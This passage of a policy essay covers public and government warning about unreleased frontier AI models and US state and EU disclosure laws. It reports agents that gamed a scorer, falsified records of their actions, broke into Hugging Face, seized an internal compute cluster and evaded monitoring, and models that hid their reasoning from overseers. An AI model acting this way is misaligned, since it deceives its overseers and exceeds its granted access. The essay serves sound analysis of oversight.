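Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. It did not mention the possibility of a model that only its developer could use. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as apparently one of the first driven by an AI agent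 and reported that the culprit was still unknown.

OpenAI also did not know at first that its own agents were involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert from one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools led it to the agents.

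The break-in is a clear counterexample to the hidden premise. OpenAI never intended to release the main model, so no customer would have discovered what it could do. The public still learned of the attack within five days and of its source within ten.

But outsiders had learned nothing about the two months of misbehaviour before the attack. Even inside OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages were. From 13 to 19 July, agents also gained access to OpenAI's research computers and took full control of one cluster. If they had attacked only OpenAI, Hugging Face would have had nothing to detect, and the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose the incident.

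Better safeguards could make such public accidents rarer. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have prevented harm, but it would also have left no outside party to witness the incident. When a company contains an incident itself, how much outsiders hear depends on the company's reporting duties.

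Future agents may also hide better. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, points out in the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that these agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to fool people, but about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined still contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, and more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. Cotra expected frontier agents to be able to set up a lasting, hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, and was not sure that such a clear warning would come again before it was too late. This forecast is about what agents will be able to do, and the agents in July did not try to stay hidden for long.

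### How much the break-in revealed about the model

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the internal model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it described the two as comparable in scale. Neither statement included a general capability score. METR's team could not query the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model. The team could describe what the agents did in great detail, but it could not measure how capable the model was.

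The attack is a poor measure of a model's capability. Hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, and METR judged that the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even running for a long time. According to Forlini, OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks. An outsider who knew only what had happened to Hugging Face could not have told whether an exceptional model or a large group of slightly weaker ones was responsible.

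The missing safeguards also complicate the comparison. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. The attack was therefore evidence of the model's behavior in one unusual setting as well as its capabilities.

Public information misled even a specialist. Before Cotra joined the investigation, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. OpenAI's first statement also described the attack as a search for solutions. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were looking for information about the scorer.

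Correcting such mistakes takes time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation of an incident to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. At today's pace of progress, that is probably soon enough. If progress were 10 times faster, 18 months' worth would take about 55 days, so an explanation that arrived after 46 days would leave only nine days before that progress was complete.

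People can still act on a warning that contains no score. The break-in gave outsiders good evidence of how the agents behaved, and that was enough to change some companies' plans. OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls within weeks. In September, Amodei cited the break-in as the second of two reasons for slowing AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

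### Staff who speak out

Employees can warn outsiders about a model before it causes harm, even if the company never plans to release it. The people who spoke to Mills in November gave such a warning, but without test scores, readers had to guess how far ahead the models were. An employee who leaked test results would give outsiders much better evidence, at greater personal risk.

Companies can also make leaks less likely. In *AI 2027*, new security clearances push out employees who sympathise with AI safety, because the company and the government fear they will talk. Automation could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, since a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who know what its models can do.

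Employees can report only what they have noticed, and the warning-time formula assumes that the developer recognises an alarming model at once. If a company takes two months to notice what its model can do, leaks from its staff start two months later than the formula assumes. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. Chan and colleagues expect people to lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults as AI takes over research.

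### Governments with early access

A government that can test a model gets the most useful kind of warning, because it can measure the model's abilities directly. If the public has to wait three months, a government with the 30 days of early access requested in President Trump's June order waits about two. With D = 18 and a speed-up of 6, the government would have one month of warning and the public none. At a speed-up of 10, the government would also learn too late.

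The order counts its 30 days back from a release date, so it sets no deadline for models that will never be released, such as the internal model in the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's Model 2. AI Frontiers had proposed in 2025 that the government extend its tests to earlier stages of development. It also suggested using the wait before release as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders could use the new model to help repair weaknesses. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview in 2026.

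A government that receives a warning may not pass it on. If a company's lead also gives its home country a military advantage, officials have a reason to keep the model secret and let the research continue, as the White House does for most of *AI 2027*. Other countries would then be the last to find out, even though they have the most to fear from that advantage.

### Rivals and published scores

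The public can get some warning of how capable the leader's models are from competitors' releases. If a rival is four months behind and releases its models two months after building them, outsiders see the leader's current level in six months, even if the leader releases nothing. In *AI 2027*, rivals' products show roughly what OpenBrain could do six months earlier, and their release prompts OpenBrain to launch Agent-3-mini. This warning is weaker if the leader's research speeds up more than its rivals', or if the rivals also keep their models internal.

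Developers' own figures can give outsiders earlier and more precise warning. Outsiders could compare the AECI score of Anthropic's November model with the scores of models they had used. They could not make such a comparison after the break-in or the staff warnings. But Anthropic chose to publish the score, and it could withhold the next one.

Regular reports would have to become more frequent as research sped up. If the decisive level would normally come 18 months after the alarming one, doubling the speed of research would shorten that interval to nine months, and a report every three months would leave at least six months to respond. At ten times the normal speed, the interval would be less than two months and could fall entirely between two quarterly reports.

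## What developers must disclose and who may look inside

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report on the risks of models they use internally, including models they never release. These reports go to state officials in confidence. The public still learns about most models at release, unless the developer chooses to disclose something earlier.

### California

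The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely by itself, or escaping control.

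A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages these risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. When the developer deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them.

SB 53 defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving METR a model to test therefore doesn't count as deploying it. A limited release like Mythos Preview's probably does, because the partners used the model to find flaws in their own software. In such a case, the public gets the report before it can use the model.

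A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot request them under the state's public records law. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures, so two companies with equally dangerous models could give very different accounts of them.

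California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and the theft of a model's weights counts only once it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, as far as is known, so whether OpenAI had to report it would depend mainly on whether the agents' evasion of OpenAI's controls met those conditions.

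SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or handling the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It does not protect them if they talk to reporters, as Mills's sources did. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

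### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's definitions word for word, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. New York officials may also pass the summaries about internal use to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows this for incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries.

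Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's duty to report on internal use as matching California's. But New York has to agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one, while California only requires the developer to announce it. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the act, so it may be able to specify some of what the text leaves vague.

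Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers' compliance. It became the first state to do so when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law sets rules for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and for publishing their reports. It also regulates what auditors can see and how long records must be kept (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

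As in New York, developers in Illinois have 72 hours to report an incident and must submit confidential risk assessments every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting process for employees, with monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's process as an advance on California's law. New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

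### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that only its developer uses, which Pistillo calls an open question. The Act applies to companies that place AI systems or models on the EU market or put AI systems "into service", which can include a company's own use. It can also apply if someone uses a system's output in the EU, even if the developer is elsewhere.

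However, the Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. A company that used an internal model only to design its successor could try to rely on both exemptions. Its case would be weaker if staff also used the model for security work or customer support, because research would no longer be the sole purpose.

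One of the Act's explanatory recitals adds another test by excluding models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The dispute may therefore depend on whether AI research is essential to an AI company's products. A model that writes the training code for next year's product seems essential.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) consider the research exemption narrow and think the Act probably covers much internal use. Even if they are right, regulators might learn little about a particular internal model. The Act's code of practice requires a detailed report when a company places a model on the market, but for internal systems the main document is the company's general safety framework.

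| Law | Trigger | What is reported | Recipient | Deadline | Gap it narrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Release to third parties | Summary of risk assessments | Public | By release | Knowledge gap, for everyone |
| California, New York, Illinois | Internal use | Summary or assessment of catastrophic risk | State officials | Every three months, or another schedule | Knowledge gap, for the state |
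| California | Critical safety incident | Date and description | State officials | 15 days | Knowledge gap, for the state |
| New York, Illinois | Critical safety incident | Date and description | State officials | 72 hours | Knowledge gap, for the state |
| Illinois | Being a large developer | Independent audit of compliance | Public | Yearly from 2028 | Knowledge gap, mainly about safety practices |
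| EU AI Act and code of practice | Placing a model on the market | Detailed model report | EU regulators | By market entry | Knowledge gap, for regulators |

None of these duties narrows the capability gap or customers' access gap.

### A model that staff use for three months

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in how these laws treat internal use: unclear scope, assessments at fixed times, and officials' dependence on what companies tell them. To see how much each matters, suppose the staff of a large developer start using a new model on 15 January 2027, improve it every week, and replace it on 15 April without ever selling it.

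California's SB 53 is clearer about internal use than Kwon and Casper's criticism suggests. Its duty to send quarterly summaries covers internal use of any extent. If a model is above the computing threshold, the company must include any assessment it makes of the risk from using the model internally. Kwon and Casper's criticism concerns a separate provision, on models that a company uses "extensively" internally. They point out that the law does not define the word, so a company could call the first month of use a pilot and put off the review its framework requires.

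Fixed reporting dates are a bigger problem. If the company reports on 1 January and 1 April, officials first hear about the model 76 days after staff started using it and two weeks before staff stop. The April summary may describe an assessment from January, although the company has updated the model ten times since. Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York specifies which changes require a new disclosure between reports. Selling the model would at least have given the company a reason to settle on one version and test it.

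Officials also cannot independently check whether the summary is accurate or complete. Customers and outside researchers can notice when a released model behaves differently from its developer's description, but nobody outside the company can do that for an internal model. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because regulators need information to know what to ask for, and only the company has that information. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before they start testing.

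Illinois's audits, which became law after Kwon and Casper's paper, partly solve this problem. An auditor could compare the company's records with its framework and discover that it had skipped a review. But if staff used a model only in early 2028, an annual audit might come months after they had replaced it. In the 2027 example, no audit would be required. State officials would probably receive a confidential summary within three months, and the public would learn nothing unless something went wrong or an employee spoke out.

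### Strong models below the computing threshold

All three states' reporting duties might not cover the model if its training took too little computing. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it. A company that has trained one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, but it has to report on internal use only for its frontier models. It could leave a capable research model trained below the threshold out of its quarterly summaries.

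The threshold counts computing used for reinforcement learning and other later changes as well as the original training run. A model that starts at 8 × 10^25 operations reaches the threshold after another 2 × 10^25 of training. However, the definition does not mention the computing a larger model uses to generate training data, so a distilled model could fall below the threshold even if it had learned most of its skills from a teacher model far above it.

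Better training methods will make this problem worse unless the threshold changes. If they halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 7.5 × 10^25 in two years. A company could then train an equally dangerous model without any of these duties. The EU Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU threshold would still include the more efficient model, but only if the Act covers internal use.

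California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Companies plan how much computing they will use, so they can tell in advance whether they will cross a threshold based on it, but the amount is hard for outsiders to check. Nesov's revised estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, for example, moved them from above California's threshold to below it.

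Capability tests would target dangerous models more directly than a computing threshold, but a company cannot know the results before it trains the model. A legislature could use the computing threshold as an early trigger and test results to cover efficient models that fall below it. Companies would then have an incentive to test less thoroughly, so someone else would need to run or check the tests.

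### How a release trigger can reward secrecy

If the company in the example had sold its model, it would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments. Because it kept the model internal, it had to provide only a confidential summary. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would make this difference much larger. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators could enforce it only after a company released a system, so a company could avoid enforcement by releasing nothing.

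Federal testing is also tied to release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to understand the models' security implications before release. President Trump's June order set a 1 August deadline for a framework for voluntary reviews. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House met the deadline but would not say whether it would publish the framework. These reviews give the government more access to models headed for the market, but a model that a company never intends to sell has no release date to tie a review to.

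The current reporting duties probably change few decisions about release. A developer earns far more by selling a good model than it saves by avoiding a report, and developers published system cards before any state required them. The effect could be larger for a model whose main value is in research, since its developer gives up little by not selling it. A long compulsory delay before release would also be a stronger incentive to keep a model internal than a report is. A duty that starts at first internal use removes this incentive, because the company must meet it whether or not it sells the model.

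### Risk reports and embedded evaluators

The public has so far learned more about unreleased models from voluntary disclosure than from these laws. No state law required Anthropic to tell the public about Model 2, which it did 30 days after the date its August risk report describes.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, before the models are used internally or released, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to staff. This could nearly close the access and knowledge gaps for the evaluators, but everyone else would still depend on what the evaluators publish.

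Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. In practice, METR's right to publish its conclusions does not extend to all the evidence for them. Its assessment of Anthropic's research, published three weeks later, had to leave out most of its best evidence.

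Another difficulty is that developers may pay their own evaluators. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on this contract, but it still has a reason to keep a large customer happy.

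There are also no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. A company could give them full access to a released model and very little access to the internal model its researchers use. An evaluator who can see the list of models running on the company's computers could discover this, but one who can only request information might not know what to ask for.

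### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks in the two-page document. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should verify that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

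Because the checks begin during training, the Accord should cover models that a company never releases. It could narrow the knowledge gap for auditors and directors, but the reports go to the board, not to the government or the public. The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could help answer the open questions about embedded evaluators.

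### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, Parekh reports, citing Reuters. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier development.

A wait reduces the time for which a company's researchers can use a model before outsiders can:

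remaining head start = release lag − wait

If outsiders wait 105 days, as they did between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, a developer that waits 14 days still has a 91-day head start. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would leave a head start of 15 to 45 days. Such waits narrow the access gap for AI research but give outsiders no information about the model.

The wait could also slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose a company needs G days to get from one model to the next if it uses each as soon as it is ready, and must now wait w days first. If it made no progress at all during the wait, each cycle would take longer by a factor of

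(G + w) / G

| Days from one model to the next | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 1.16 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 30 | 1.47 | 3 | 4 |

These are the largest effects a wait could have, because staff can continue their research with the previous model. But a fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up, unlike quarterly reports, which become less useful. The main weakness of a fixed wait is that it depends on what counts as a new model. A company that updates the same model every week could argue that it never has a new one, so a law would need to specify how much improvement triggers another wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait also doesn't stop a rival from using its own new model immediately.

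Delaying training may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, from November to January, would postpone them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about a twentieth of the delay. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods. The six weeks may still be valuable if Anthropic uses them to fix specific security weaknesses, which may take less time than solving alignment.

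### What developers can safely disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each, and is meant to help developers prepare both public documents and the private reports that laws require. Information that would be dangerous to publish may still be safe to give to a regulator.

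Publishing an internal model's score on a general index would let outsiders calculate the capability gap without showing rivals how to achieve that score. It might make the company more attractive to thieves, but a leading developer is already an obvious target. Pretraining losses reveal more about a company's technical progress, as Pachocki acknowledged when publishing OpenAI's. The training methods behind a score would help rivals most, and outsiders rarely need them to judge the danger.

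Information about usage can also help show whether the gap is likely to grow. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies publish information about trends and risks in automating AI research, so that outside experts can model the effects. For this purpose, companies could report the share of research done by AI, or the computing it uses, without identifying individual projects, but a detailed list of the tasks AI does best would show competitors what to automate.

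Publishing safety measures in full could help someone evade them. Outsiders need to know whether monitoring covers internal agents and how often it fails, but they don't need the exact rules that trigger an alarm. Governance is easier to disclose, because a company can reveal who approves internal use, and whether that person has ever refused, without helping a thief or a competitor much.

California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. Some redaction is reasonable, although it also lets a company hide embarrassing facts. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted original for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and an investigator may later be able to check whether the stated reason was genuine.

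The confidential summaries about internal use may never reach the public in any form. California will publish annual reports on safety incidents from 2027, with the companies' names removed, but the law does not require these reports to cover the summaries. New York's reports, which begin in 2028, may include any other information its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. New York officials could therefore tell the public something about unreleased models, but they must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.
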